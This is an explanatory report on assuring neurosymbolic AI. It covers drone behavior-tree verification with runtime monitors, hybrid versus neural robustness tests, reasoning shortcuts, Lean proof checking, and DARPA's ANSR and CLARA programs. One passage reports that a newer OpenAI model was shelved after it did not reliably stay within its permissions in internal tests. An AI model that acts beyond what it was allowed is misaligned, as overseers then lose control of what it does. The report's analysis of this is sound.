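In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues at Vanderbilt (2024) describe proving a grid controller correct for a drone in a simulated neighborhood. The proof assumed that the drone never moved more than one square at a time, so the drone had to fly slowly. When they flew it faster, it could crash or get stuck in a loop.

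The solution was to add two monitors to the tree. The drone tries to move two squares at a time. One monitor checks whether the move would put it on an obstacle, and the other checks whether the move would reverse the drone's direction, which can start an endless loop between two squares. If either monitor detects a violation, the tree moves the drone one square instead.

The user writes each monitored rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, and software converts it into a small state machine. As the drone flies, the monitor keeps a list of the states the machine could be in. When no possible state remains, the rule can no longer hold, and the monitor reports a violation. NASA's Copilot, a rival monitor generator, was about as fast, but its version of the loop monitor reported violations one step late, too late to prevent the move.

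BehaVerify can also check the monitors together with the tree, which matters because a correct warning is useless if the tree doesn't act on it. When the researchers removed the obstacle monitor from the model, nuXmv found a case where the drone crashed, and when they removed the loop monitor, it found one where the drone got stuck between two points.

The table gives the properties, model sizes and run times from the two Vanderbilt studies.

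| Model | Property | Time to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with a height limit, 7.5 million reachable states | stays within the height limit | 87 seconds | proved |
| The same drone with a simplified tree, 95,000 reachable states | stays within the height limit | 0.5 seconds | proved |
| Neural drone on a 10 by 10 grid | never hits an obstacle | about 1 second | proved for both networks |
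| Neural drone on a 10 by 10 grid | always reaches an open goal | 9 to 33 seconds | proved for one network, false for the other |
| Drone with monitors on a 9 by 9 grid | always reaches an open goal | about 25 minutes | proved |

The researchers also proved that the drone with monitors avoids obstacles on larger grids, but they proved that it reaches the goal on only one small grid. That proof took 25 minutes on a faster computer than they used for the others. A search mission needs both kinds of property, but proving that a system never does something is usually much easier than proving that it eventually does something, because the first requires checking only for individual bad states, while the second requires reasoning about endless sequences of states.

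### Checking what the drone sees

None of these proofs covers a camera. Project abstracts and papers on autonomous systems treat this gap as a general problem. CPS-VO's *Neuro-Symbolic Bridge* describes a "fundamental mismatch" between the uncertain output of neural networks and the assumptions of the symbolic components that use it.

One way to narrow the gap is to measure perception error and build it into the proof, as *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) does. In conformal prediction, engineers compare a sensor's readings with the true values in test cases, then choose a limit that a new error has, say, a 95% chance of staying within. If the limit for the drone's depth sensor is 2 m, the monitor in the wall example should require a reading of 13 m instead of 11 m at 10 m/s.

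A single error limit can be larger than necessary in some situations, because errors often depend on the situation. Suppose errors stay within 0.5 m for walls nearer than 20 m but reach 3 m for more distant ones. At 10 m/s, a 3 m limit everywhere would require a reading of 14 m, while a limit that varies with the situation would require only 11.5 m and leave the drone more room to fly.

The resulting guarantee is weaker because it holds only with a stated probability, and only if the flight resembles the test cases. The probability also has to cover the whole flight. A drone that takes ten readings a second takes 3,000 in five minutes, and a 95% limit on each reading would allow about 150 of them to fall outside the limit.

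It is unclear how far ANSR's teams have got with this problem. SRI describes its TrinityNS framework on its project page but reports no test of perception there. SRI, Berkeley and Collins Aerospace don't appear to have published a proof or an error limit for the perception software in the ANSR mission, though one could exist in a paper that doesn't mention the program. Vanderbilt's results cover the logic of trees and movement on grids, with correct positions supplied.

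No public result appears to cover a whole mission, from camera images to the common operating picture. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* describes the DARPA project that funded BehaVerify. The project's two work areas have the same names as ANSR's first two. According to the page, the expected advantages of neurosymbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples", and the project was meant to help fill that gap. BehaVerify's code has run on real quadcopters and underwater vehicles, but those runs don't extend the proof to the robots' surroundings.

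### Proofs about a model

The main objection to all this work is that a proof applies to a model and a specification, which may not match the world the drone flies in. The drone can misread distances, and the model of its movement can be wrong. If a strong wind reduces the drone's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², it needs 13.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, so it will hit a wall 12 m away even though it is inside its "assured region".

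The specification can also leave something out. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt another group's published behavior tree for a drone in BehaVerify and found that the drone could fail to land with a critically low battery, because the tree resumed an earlier movement and skipped the battery check. The other group had missed the flaw because its specification didn't require a battery check. Anderson and colleagues warned of the same problem with their own method, writing that inexperienced users "may feel an unwarranted sense of security".

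Defenders of formal methods reply that although a proof can't cover everything in the world, it makes its assumptions explicit, so engineers can monitor them in flight. A drone could compare how quickly it slows down with what the model predicts, and lower its speed limit if its braking is weaker than expected. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) describes a design called Simplex, in which a monitor switches from a high-performance component to a safer one, for example when a network's output is doubtful.

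This works well for braking, which a drone can measure fairly directly, but less well for perception. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is valid only if the system correctly translates physical and neural states into the symbols the monitor reads. If a monitor uses the same depth reading as the planner, it won't catch an error in that reading. A second type of sensor can catch some of those errors, but fog may affect both sensors. Monitors also have to trigger the fallback sparingly because, as DARPA noted, a drone that keeps switching to it doesn't complete the mission.

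The other half of the reply is the assurance case, a structured argument that connects a safety claim to the evidence for each part of it. For the wall example, the claim that the drone won't crash would rest on the proof about the monitor, test flights that measured braking, and data on the depth sensor's errors. An evaluator can then challenge each part separately. Vanderbilt planned to assemble such arguments using probabilities and to update the estimated risk during a flight.

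Probabilities also help identify which part of the argument needs work. Suppose there is at most a 1% chance that the depth error exceeds its limit during a flight, and at most a 0.1% chance that the brakes are weaker than assumed. If those are the only assumptions, the chance that the proof doesn't apply is at most 1.1%, even if the two problems tend to occur together. Nearly all of that comes from the depth error, so a better depth sensor could reduce the total severalfold, while proving more about the monitor would hardly change it. Neither DARPA nor Vanderbilt appears to have published a completed assurance case for the ANSR drone, so no such figure is available for the mission.

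## Controlled tests of neurosymbolic against purely neural models

Neither of the ANSR drone studies compared a hybrid with a purely neural system. A fair test would give both systems the same task, the same data and the same network, so that the symbolic part is the only difference. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. The team, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, compared the two designs on accuracy, calibration, and resistance to damaged inputs and deliberate attacks.

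The study addresses much the same question as ANSR but isn't a DARPA result. According to its funding note, the laboratory's own research program paid for it under a Department of Energy contract.

### How Scallop joins a network to rules

Richards and colleagues built their hybrids with the programming language Scallop (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023). As in the digit-adding program, a network outputs facts with probabilities, and written rules combine them into an answer. A proof is a set of facts that is enough to derive an answer, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those facts. If a proof requires a fact to be false, Scallop uses one minus that fact's probability.

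Suppose the task is to add two digits. The network gives the first picture a 0.6 chance of being a 3, 0.3 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being an 8. It gives the second a 0.7 chance of being a 5, 0.2 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being a 0. Three proofs lead to a total of 8:

- 3 + 5, with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42
- 5 + 3, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
- 8 + 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Together they give a total of 8 a probability of 0.49. The next likeliest total is 10, at 0.21, so the program answers 8.

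Adding the proofs' probabilities works here because a picture can't be both a 3 and a 5, but it fails when proofs overlap. Suppose two routes through a maze are each two squares long and share their first square. If each square is safe with probability 0.9, each route is safe with probability 0.81. Adding these would give 1.62, but a probability can't exceed 1. Scallop instead calculates the chance that at least one route is safe, which is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.891.

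This calculation becomes slow when there are many proofs. Five digits can combine in 100,000 ways, and 6,000 of them add up to 22. Scallop therefore keeps only the k most likely proofs of each answer. In the two-digit example, the calculated probability of a total of 8 is 0.42 with k = 1 and 0.48 with k = 2, and the answer doesn't change.

The choice of k also affects learning. If the correct total is 8, training raises the probability of that total. With k = 1, it raises only the network's estimates for a 3 in the first picture and a 5 in the second. With k = 3, it also slightly raises the estimates for the digits in the other two proofs. Li and colleagues found that k = 3 is usually a good choice.

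### The same network with and without rules

For the digit tasks, Richards and colleagues used an image network that turns each picture into 1,024 numbers. In the neural version, a second, smaller network learns to combine these numbers into an answer. In the hybrid, a Scallop program replaces the second network. Both versions learn from the final answers alone, with no labels for individual digits.

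Besides accuracy, the researchers measured calibration, which is how well a system's confidence matches its results. Answers given with 90% confidence should be right about 90% of the time. The researchers also damaged the pictures, for example with fog, rotation or blur, and attacked both systems with tiny changes to the input. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and, in the hybrid, of the rules. The score in both tests is the share of its original accuracy that a system loses, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a loss of 25%.

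| Task | Neural accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Neural loss to attack | Hybrid loss to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 digits | 98.4% | 98.6% | 8.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Add 3 digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18.1% | 6.6–6.7% |
| Add 5 digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% |
| Count the 3s and 4s in 5 pictures | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Classify photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
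| Identify leaves | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
| Recognize spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |
| Decide whether a line joins two dots (Pathfinder) | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |

The hybrid ranges cover different values of k. Attack strength varied between tasks, so the losses are comparable only within a row.

### Where the rules helped

The five-digit sum gave the most dramatic result, but it is the least informative about attacks because the neural system was wrong most of the time even without one. Its failure may also reflect a shortage of examples. Totals near 22 are common, while totals of 0 and 45 each come up about once in 100,000 random sets of five digits. On the three-digit sum, the neural system scored 28% with a tenth of the training data and 93% with a quarter, so more data might have improved its five-digit score as well. The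 hybrid needed far less data, reaching 92% on the three-digit sum with a twentieth of the training set.

Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test of robustness, because the two systems were almost equally accurate before the attacks. The attacks reduced the neural system's accuracy by 31% and the hybrids' by 7 to 9%.

The addition results suggest why. An attacker can't change the rule for addition, so the only way to make the hybrid fail is to make it misread a digit. The two-digit result implies that the attack makes the hybrid misread about 2.25% of digits. If each digit is equally vulnerable, the hybrid should lose 6.6% of its accuracy with three digits and 10.8% with five. With k = 3, it lost 6.6% and 10.4%. The same calculation for the neural system predicts losses of 12% and 19%, but the actual losses were 18% and 99%. The extra losses are consistent with Richards and colleagues' explanation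 that learned addition is itself a weak point, and more so as the number of digits increases.

Damaged pictures also reduced the hybrids' accuracy less than the neural system's. On the five-digit sum, the hybrids lost 48% of their accuracy, compared with 58% for the neural system. On the five-picture count, they lost 13 to 15%, compared with 28%. DARPA wanted ANSR systems to lose less than 5% in altered scenes, though on a very different task. No hybrid in the study kept its loss below 5% on damaged pictures, even when adding or counting only two digits.

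Calibration results were mixed. The hybrids' confidence was far more accurate than the neural system's on the five-digit sum and about as accurate on the other digit tasks, but their worst errors in confidence were often larger. Richards and colleagues think this is partly because a hybrid's probabilities may not add to 1. In the two-digit example, the probabilities of the possible totals add to only 0.93 when k = 1, because Scallop discards the less likely proofs.

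Li and colleagues reported an even larger reduction in training data. In a game based on Pac-Man, a player on a five-by-five grid had to reach a flag without meeting an enemy, and the software saw only a picture of the grid. A neural system succeeded in 84.9% of games after 50,000 practice games, while a Scallop hybrid succeeded in 99.4% after 50. The hybrid's network only had to identify what was in each square, and its rules found a safe path. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their program contained the rules of the game, which the neural system had to discover. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of supplying rules that are already known, which was large in this game.

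They also reported a 25% improvement over other systems on questions about family relationships in short texts. Those systems included a version of GPT-3 trained for the task, but no current language model.

### Where the rules did not help

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The neural system chose a class directly. The hybrids used a network to detect 11 features, such as "has wheels" and "is a mammal", and a table to convert the features into a class. The hybrids were about six percentage points less accurate, and their confidence was less reliable. With a twentieth of the training data, the accuracy gap grew to 11 points. The figures from Richards and colleagues imply that accuracy under attack was about 2% for the neural system and 2 to 4% for the hybrids, so the attacks effectively defeated both. These figures don't support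 their statement that the neural system was still more accurate under attack.

The table lists attributes that photographs often don't show. In the table, a cat differs from a dog only in having retractable claws, which are rarely visible in a small picture, and a deer differs from a horse only in having antlers, which many deer lack. An airplane is listed as having wheels, which are usually folded away in flight. A network that learns to output "retractable claws" for cats has probably learned what cats look like and attached the wrong name to it.

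The hybrids were no better than the purely neural models at identifying leaves and were easier to attack, even though leaf shapes, edges and textures are visible. The rule in this case was only a lookup from a leaf's features to its species, which a neural network can probably learn without help.

In the speech test, the systems had to recognize 13 short words. The hybrids used a network to identify up to six speech sounds and rules to match the sequence to a word. Two of the four hybrids were slightly more accurate than the neural system, but all four were much easier to attack. One reason could be that people pronounce the same word differently, so a fixed sequence of sounds is only approximately right. The hybrid and neural systems also used different measures of error in training, so this comparison is less strict than the one with digits.

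The speech hybrids' one advantage was a smaller gap in accuracy between well-represented and poorly represented groups of speakers at k = 20, where it was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 6.5 for the neural system. At k = 3 the hybrid's gap was 11.2 points, and the main results have no margins of error, so the improvement needs confirming.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Pathfinder shows a more serious problem. Each picture contains two dots and some curved, dashed lines, and the system has to decide whether a line joins the dots. The hybrid's network estimates whether each of the 1,024 pixels belongs to a dot and whether a line connects each of 1,984 pairs of neighboring pixels. The hybrid then applies rules to check for an unbroken chain of connections from one dot to the other.

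Richards and colleagues plotted the network's output and found that it marked the same small circuit of connections in every picture, wherever the real lines were. It encoded the answer by turning a single dot on or off. When the dot was on, the rules found a chain and output "yes"; otherwise they output "no", so they only relayed an answer the network had already determined.

The hybrid was as accurate as the neural system, so a comparison of accuracy would not have exposed the problem. Under attack, the hybrid kept at most 3% of its accuracy, while the neural system kept 29%. A single switch may be easy for an attacker to flip, but we can't conclude from the study that the wrong symbols caused the weakness, because it didn't include a Pathfinder hybrid with correct symbols. The hybrid's readable symbols did make the fault visible, and the neural system's dots and lines could not have been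 plotted in the same way.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a hybrid gives accurate answers that obey its rules, but its symbols mean the wrong things. In their digit-addition example, the training data contains only pictures of a 4 and a 5 with a total of 9, and pictures of a 3 and a 2 with a total of 5. A network could read every digit correctly. It could also read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both totals right while obeying the rule for addition, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

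The first pair, a 4 and a 5, can be read in ten ways that add up to 9, and the second, a 2 and a 3, in six ways that add up to 5. Of the 60 combined readings that fit the data perfectly, 59 are wrong. Two more examples rule out all 59. If two 5s add up to 10, the 5 must be read as 5, so the 4 must be read as 4. If a 5 and a 3 add up to 8, the 3 must be read as 3, so the 2 must be read as 2.

### When training can find the right symbols

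More data doesn't always teach a network to read symbols correctly. Suppose the task is to say whether two handwritten bits, each 0 or 1, are different. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 will always give the right answer, because swapping both symbols leaves the answer unchanged, so more examples won't correct the error. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts in general to symmetries in the rules.

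Marconato and colleagues review a theorem that explains why addition is safer. It applies when the network reads each item separately and in the same way, and when the rule gives a different answer for several copies of one symbol than for the same number of copies of another. Addition meets the second condition, because five 3s make 15 and five 4s make 20. A low error on the totals then guarantees a low error on the digits. The guarantee weakens quickly as items are added, because the limit on the digit error is proportional to the nth root of the error on the totals, where n is the number of items. For five digits, a 1% error on the totals gives a limit of about 40%, ignoring a constant factor.

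Counting 3s and 4s fails the test, because five 3s and five 4s both give a count of five. A hybrid could swap the two symbols and still count perfectly. The swap would not matter in Richards and colleagues' experiment, but it could produce wrong sums if someone reused the network to add digits.

The Pathfinder network didn't meet the theorem's first condition, because it processed the whole picture at once and could report any pattern of dots and lines. Being able to report any pattern makes shortcuts much more common. In a simplified driving task that Marconato and colleagues use, a car may go only if it sees a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Of the eight possible combinations of these facts, one means go and seven mean stop. An unrestricted network can misread any of the seven as any other without changing the decision, so 7⁷ = 823,543 ways of reading the scenes always give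 the right decision, and only one of them is correct.

A car whose network mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop for both. If engineers reused that network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would drive at pedestrians. A formal proof that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is true wouldn't guarantee that it stops for pedestrians, because the symbol doesn't mean that a pedestrian is there.

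A system can also satisfy a rule by never triggering its condition. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes this for rules of the form "if P, then Q". A network that always predicts that P is false never breaks the rule, and it may never learn to recognize Q. For example, software that never reports a pedestrian can't violate the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop".

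### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the answers. But in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of symbols, and each additional yes-or-no symbol doubles the number of combinations.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a version in which people label only a few examples of each concept and the network classifies new inputs by their similarity to these examples. The paper reports large improvements in learning the right concepts, including on a driving dataset. The method assumes that the network represents examples of the same concept similarly, which may not hold for concepts such as "hostile".

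Another approach is to change the task. Engineers can add a rule, such as that a traffic light can't be red and green at once, so that confusing a pedestrian with a red light would sometimes break the rule. They can also train the network on two tasks together. Marconato and colleagues suggest asking for the product of two digits as well as the sum, which cuts the 60 readings in their example to four. They write that only the correct reading survives, but the sum and the product are the same in either order, so a network could still swap the 4 with the 5, or the 3 with the 2.

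Researchers can also change what the network can learn, for example by making it read each item separately or redraw the picture from its symbols. A network that gives a 2 and a 5 the same symbol can't redraw both, but one that swaps their symbols can, because it can learn to draw a 2 from the symbol for 5 and a 5 from the symbol for 2.

Only four of the ten remedies in Marconato and colleagues' table have been tested on the driving dataset. None of the four, including labeling the concepts, prevented every shortcut. The remedies work better on digits and simple shapes, where researchers can control what the pictures contain.

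Engineers who can't prevent shortcuts can still look for them. A program called countrss estimates, before training, how many shortcuts a task allows. Engineers can also compare several equally accurate hybrids that were trained separately. If the hybrids assign different symbols to the same input, at least one has learned a shortcut, but if they assign the same symbols, they may all have learned the same shortcut.

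### What the benefit depends on

The hybrids had a clear advantage in addition, counting and the Pac-Man game. In each case, somebody could write down the complete rule, the rule had no exceptions, and the network's input included everything the symbols referred to. The rule was also hard for a network to learn from examples. A lookup table for leaves probably added nothing because a network could learn it easily. Richards and colleagues similarly concluded that, when the two kinds of system were equally accurate, the hybrids were more trustworthy only if they used logical operations such as counting and arithmetic.

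Their evidence comes from one hybrid tool and small networks on academic datasets, as they acknowledge, and doesn't include a drone or a large language model. The conditions still help explain which parts of DARPA's problem suit symbolic rules. NEUSIS's rule that a car can't be inside a wall is exact as long as the map is right. Nobody has an equally exact rule for telling a fighter from a civilian, and the deciding evidence, such as a person's intentions, may not appear in the camera image.

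## CLARA and the language models that call on solvers

The controlled tests used small networks, but most of the industry's money has gone into very large ones. DARPA called that trend "not sustainable" in its 2022 solicitation for ANSR. It also objected that people in defense must be able to audit and trust a system, and that objection has held up much better than its prediction about the trend.

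### A forecast about size

DARPA had a reason for its prediction: researchers had found "scaling laws", in which a model's error falls as a power of the computing used to train it. For example, if the error is proportional to C^(−0.1), where C is the amount of computing, ten times as much computing cuts the error by only 21%, and halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much.

Companies paid the cost anyway. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before. Modest reductions in error also brought large gains on practical tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the longest task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released nine months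 after DARPA's solicitation. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

Progress in mathematics was just as fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. According to QbitAI (2026), the best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025, though Epoch AI, which runs the test, has since corrected it and removed some problems.

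These gains came partly from size, but also from changes in training, such as rewarding correct solutions, and from giving models software tools. Nobody knows how long spending can keep growing, so DARPA could still prove right about sustainability in the long run. But it was a mistake in 2022 to plan for large models to stall within a few years.

None of these scores measures assurance. METR's figure describes tasks that a model fails half the time. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. The report concerns one unreleased model and comes from a newspaper rather than a published evaluation. But this is the kind of failure DARPA worried about, because an engineer can't find and correct a faulty rule in a model's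 weights.

### A language model and a separate program

Industry adopted hybrids, but in a looser form than the one DARPA sketched for ANSR. In these systems, a language model writes code, a database query or a proof, and an ordinary program runs or checks it. ASKEM's Terarium, in which a language model writes code for a modeling tool, partly works this way.

*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) gives the example of a language model that may get the distance from Chicago to Tokyo wrong when it answers from memory. With an extension to Wolfram Alpha, a program that looks up and calculates facts, the model only has to turn the question into a lookup. Logic-LM, another system the paper describes, uses a language model to translate a problem into logical formulas and a solver to work out the answer.

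A program that runs a model's code guarantees only that it followed the code's instructions. If a user asks how many flights last at least five hours and the model writes a query for flights longer than five hours, the database will count the query's results correctly but leave out every flight of exactly five hours. A proof checker offers a stronger guarantee because it can reject what the model wrote.

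### A proof checked by Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that many mathematicians use. Suppose someone asks a language model to prove that the sum of two even whole numbers is even. It might write this:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement. In Lean's mathematical library, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. The next two lines use this definition to name a number a with m = a + a and a number b with n = b + b. The last line gives a + b as the number that shows m + n is even, and calls omega, an automatic procedure for arithmetic, to confirm that m + n = (a + b) + (a + b).

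Lean turns the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program, the kernel, checks them against the rules of logic. If the model had offered a + 1 instead of a + b, omega would have failed and Lean would have rejected the proof. It doesn't matter how the model found the proof or how many bad ones it wrote first. A reader has to trust the kernel and make sure that the proof doesn't rest on an unproved assumption. Lean's placeholder "sorry", for instance, stands in for any missing proof and triggers only a warning.

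Lean can't check that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a drone never flies past a wall, and expresses this as a claim that the distance left to the wall is never negative:

```
theorem never_past_wall (wall drone : ℕ) :
    0 ≤ wall - drone := Nat.zero_le _
```

Lean accepts this proof, but the theorem does not show that the drone is safe. The symbol ℕ stands for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which include no negatives, so Lean defines 10 − 15 in ℕ as 0. The theorem therefore holds even for a drone at position 15 that has flown through a wall at position 10. If the engineer replaces ℕ with ℤ, the symbol for integers, the statement becomes false and Lean rejects the proof, but a person has to notice that ℕ is the wrong symbol.

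### The 722 manuscripts

The largest public case so far came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a result about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Both subjects are connected to famous unsolved problems. OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

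Without a Lean proof, a mathematician has to check the whole argument, and a language model can write a convincing argument with a gap in it. A Lean proof lets the mathematician concentrate on the formal statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Checking them is still a serious task in advanced geometry, because the statement may depend on a long chain of definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes the theorem's meaning, just as ℕ did in the drone example.

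Mathematics suits this method because mathematicians can usually state exactly what they want to prove. An instruction to stay within an authorized scope is much harder to state exactly. An engineer can list the computers that an AI agent may contact, and an ordinary program can enforce the list. But no one has a formal definition of an action that goes beyond what the user wanted, so a checker cannot test for one.

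### CLARA's objection to added-on tools

When DARPA opened CLARA in February 2026, it criticized these loose hybrids. On the program's web page, *CLARA*, the agency writes that the dominant approach in industry is to "tack" reasoning components onto a language model or similar system, and that systems built this way typically have "weak assurance".

DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) distinguishes CLARA from added-on designs, which usually consist of a learned model that sends requests to an outside reasoning system. CLARA requires the learned model's own training and answers to be based on logical reasoning.

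DARPA hasn't published a test that supports the criticism. In his slides for the program, Grosof, CLARA's manager, cites two 2025 studies of whether language models reason reliably. Both examined models without a solver, so neither measured how much a solver helps. Lean is also a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim, because it is entirely separate from the language model and yet should reject every false proof.

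The criticism is more convincing when the model can skip the tool or when the tool receives only part of a decision. One of Grosof's examples is a rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. If the rule is in a separate program that receives only the model's report, a bus left out of that report won't trigger it. Grosof wants developers to build such rules into the model, where they could influence its training as well as its final answer, but the model would still have to recognize the bus.

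### Putting three kinds of AI on one logic

CLARA teams are to combine logic programs, neural networks and Bayesian models, which update probabilities as evidence arrives. DARPA counts language models as a kind of neural network, so teams may use them. Grosof plans to extend the logic until it can also describe learning and probability, so that one system of proof covers all the parts. DeepProbLog, which trains a digit-reading network through written rules, is his main evidence that this is possible.

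Another idea in the slides is to carry out rules by multiplying matrices, which is also how computers run neural networks. For the rule "sound the alarm if the drone is near a wall and flying fast", a row of the matrix has 0.5 under "near" and 0.5 under "fast". This row is multiplied by the facts, which are 1 if true and 0 if false, and the alarm sounds if the result reaches 1. If both facts are true, the result is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but if only one is true, it is 0.5. Repeating the multiplication lets the conclusion of one rule trigger the next. This could ease a difficulty the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) described in a press release, that rules and neural networks run on very different computer architectures.

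Grosof also lists concept bottlenecks, in which a network must output named features before the system reaches an answer. The photograph classifiers in Richards and colleagues' tests worked in a similar way and probably attached the wrong names to some features. When someone asked DARPA who would connect network outputs to the right symbols, it replied that the teams' techniques could address this. None of DARPA's published targets measures whether a symbol's meaning matches its name.

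The second technical problem is computing time. To describe every possible relationship among 600 yes-or-no statements, a Bayesian model needs a probability for each of 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 181 digits. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, the model needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 probabilities.

The saving depends on the groups being independent. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time and the model puts them in separate groups, it will estimate that they fail together 0.01% of the time. But if fog causes every failure of both, the true figure is 1%, a hundred times higher. Engineers often don't know the right groups in advance, and DARPA expects learning them from data to be one of the program's technical challenges.

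Grosof proposes saving time another way, by letting the reasoning engine return "undefined" when a question would take too long to work through. This keeps the system fast and avoids a false answer, but a user in a hurry may get no answer.

Someone also has to choose how high a probability must be before a system acts on it, because logic can't settle that. One questioner asked DARPA how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before a system could allow a school bus inside a target area. DARPA gave no threshold and said that CLARA would focus on producing probabilities and information about them, such as upper and lower bounds.

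### Targets, money and status

CLARA uses "assurance" in a narrower sense than ANSR did. It means that a program can prove the system's answers automatically and that people can follow the proofs. Grosof wants each step of an explanation to open into no more than ten smaller ones. The slides set these targets:

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | full, with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's | same |
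| Kinds of AI combined | at least two, one learned and one logical | at least three, two of them learned |
| Computing time | grows polynomially when answering | also when training |
| Reliability on combined tasks | better than a conventionally built system | same |
| Training data for a new task | no target | less than the best existing system needs |
| Shared library of tools | works in the evaluators' tests | same |

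When solving time grows polynomially, doubling the size of a problem multiplies the time by a roughly constant factor, such as eight, whereas under exponential growth each added statement can double the time.

ANSR's published studies don't compare a hybrid and a conventional system on the same task, and CLARA's reliability target comes closest to requiring that comparison. But each team proposes its own task, data and rival system, so a team could choose a task that suits its method. In response to a similar concern, DARPA said that evaluators will validate the results and set further problems at two hackathons. No target covers deliberate attacks, although ANSR's definition of trustworthiness included them. Even a fully verifiable answer can be wrong, because a valid proof can start from a misread input.

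Grosof's best example of what logic can do is a 2015 pilot that he helped run. It applied the US Federal Reserve's Regulation W, which limits dealings between banks and their affiliates, and gave a proof for each answer. He reports that it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, essentially manual process and had about 100 times fewer false alarms. A banking regulation is a favorable case because it is already written as rules and applying it doesn't require recognizing images. But DARPA told CLARA's teams not to assume that the rules for their tasks will be available in advance, so their systems may have to learn them from data.

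Each award is worth at most $2 million over both phases, including up to $60,000 in hackathon prizes. SRI's share of ANSR was more than twice as large. CLARA teams have to pay for computing out of their awards, and DARPA won't supply a language model. The money is enough for theory and experiments with small models or existing open ones, but not for training a large model from scratch. DARPA expects teams to release their software as open source.

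In March 2026, DARPA set 16 June as the target date for awards, six days before work was due to start. It left the number of awards open and doesn't appear to have named the winning teams or published any results. If work started on time, phase 1 will end in September 2027 and the program in June 2028. Outside CLARA, the Defense Department is also funding a related five-year, $7.5 million university project, led from Rutgers, that aims to give systems combining learning and rules a mathematical foundation (Ventsias, 2026).

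### The dispute over scaling

*Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI's "overreliance" on more data, computing power and weights. Velasquez and his co-author Sandeep Neema managed ANSR for DARPA, and another co-author works at the Johns Hopkins laboratory that evaluates the program. They know the field well but also have a stake in it.

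Velasquez and colleagues accept that scaling has brought success, but object that it has narrowed research, shut out people who don't work for large technology companies, and raised doubts about sustainability. In the University of Colorado Boulder press release, Velasquez said he wanted a return to a time when anyone could contribute to the best AI without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. This complaint is partly about who gets to build AI, so the failure of the 2022 forecast doesn't refute it.

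Belle and Marcus argue instead that recent successes count as successes for neurosymbolic AI. Their strongest example is AlphaGeometry, in which a Google DeepMind language model works with a symbolic deduction engine to prove geometry theorems. Google DeepMind itself calls the system neuro-symbolic. Belle and Marcus also include AlphaProof, which searches for proofs that Lean can check, and language models that use code interpreters.

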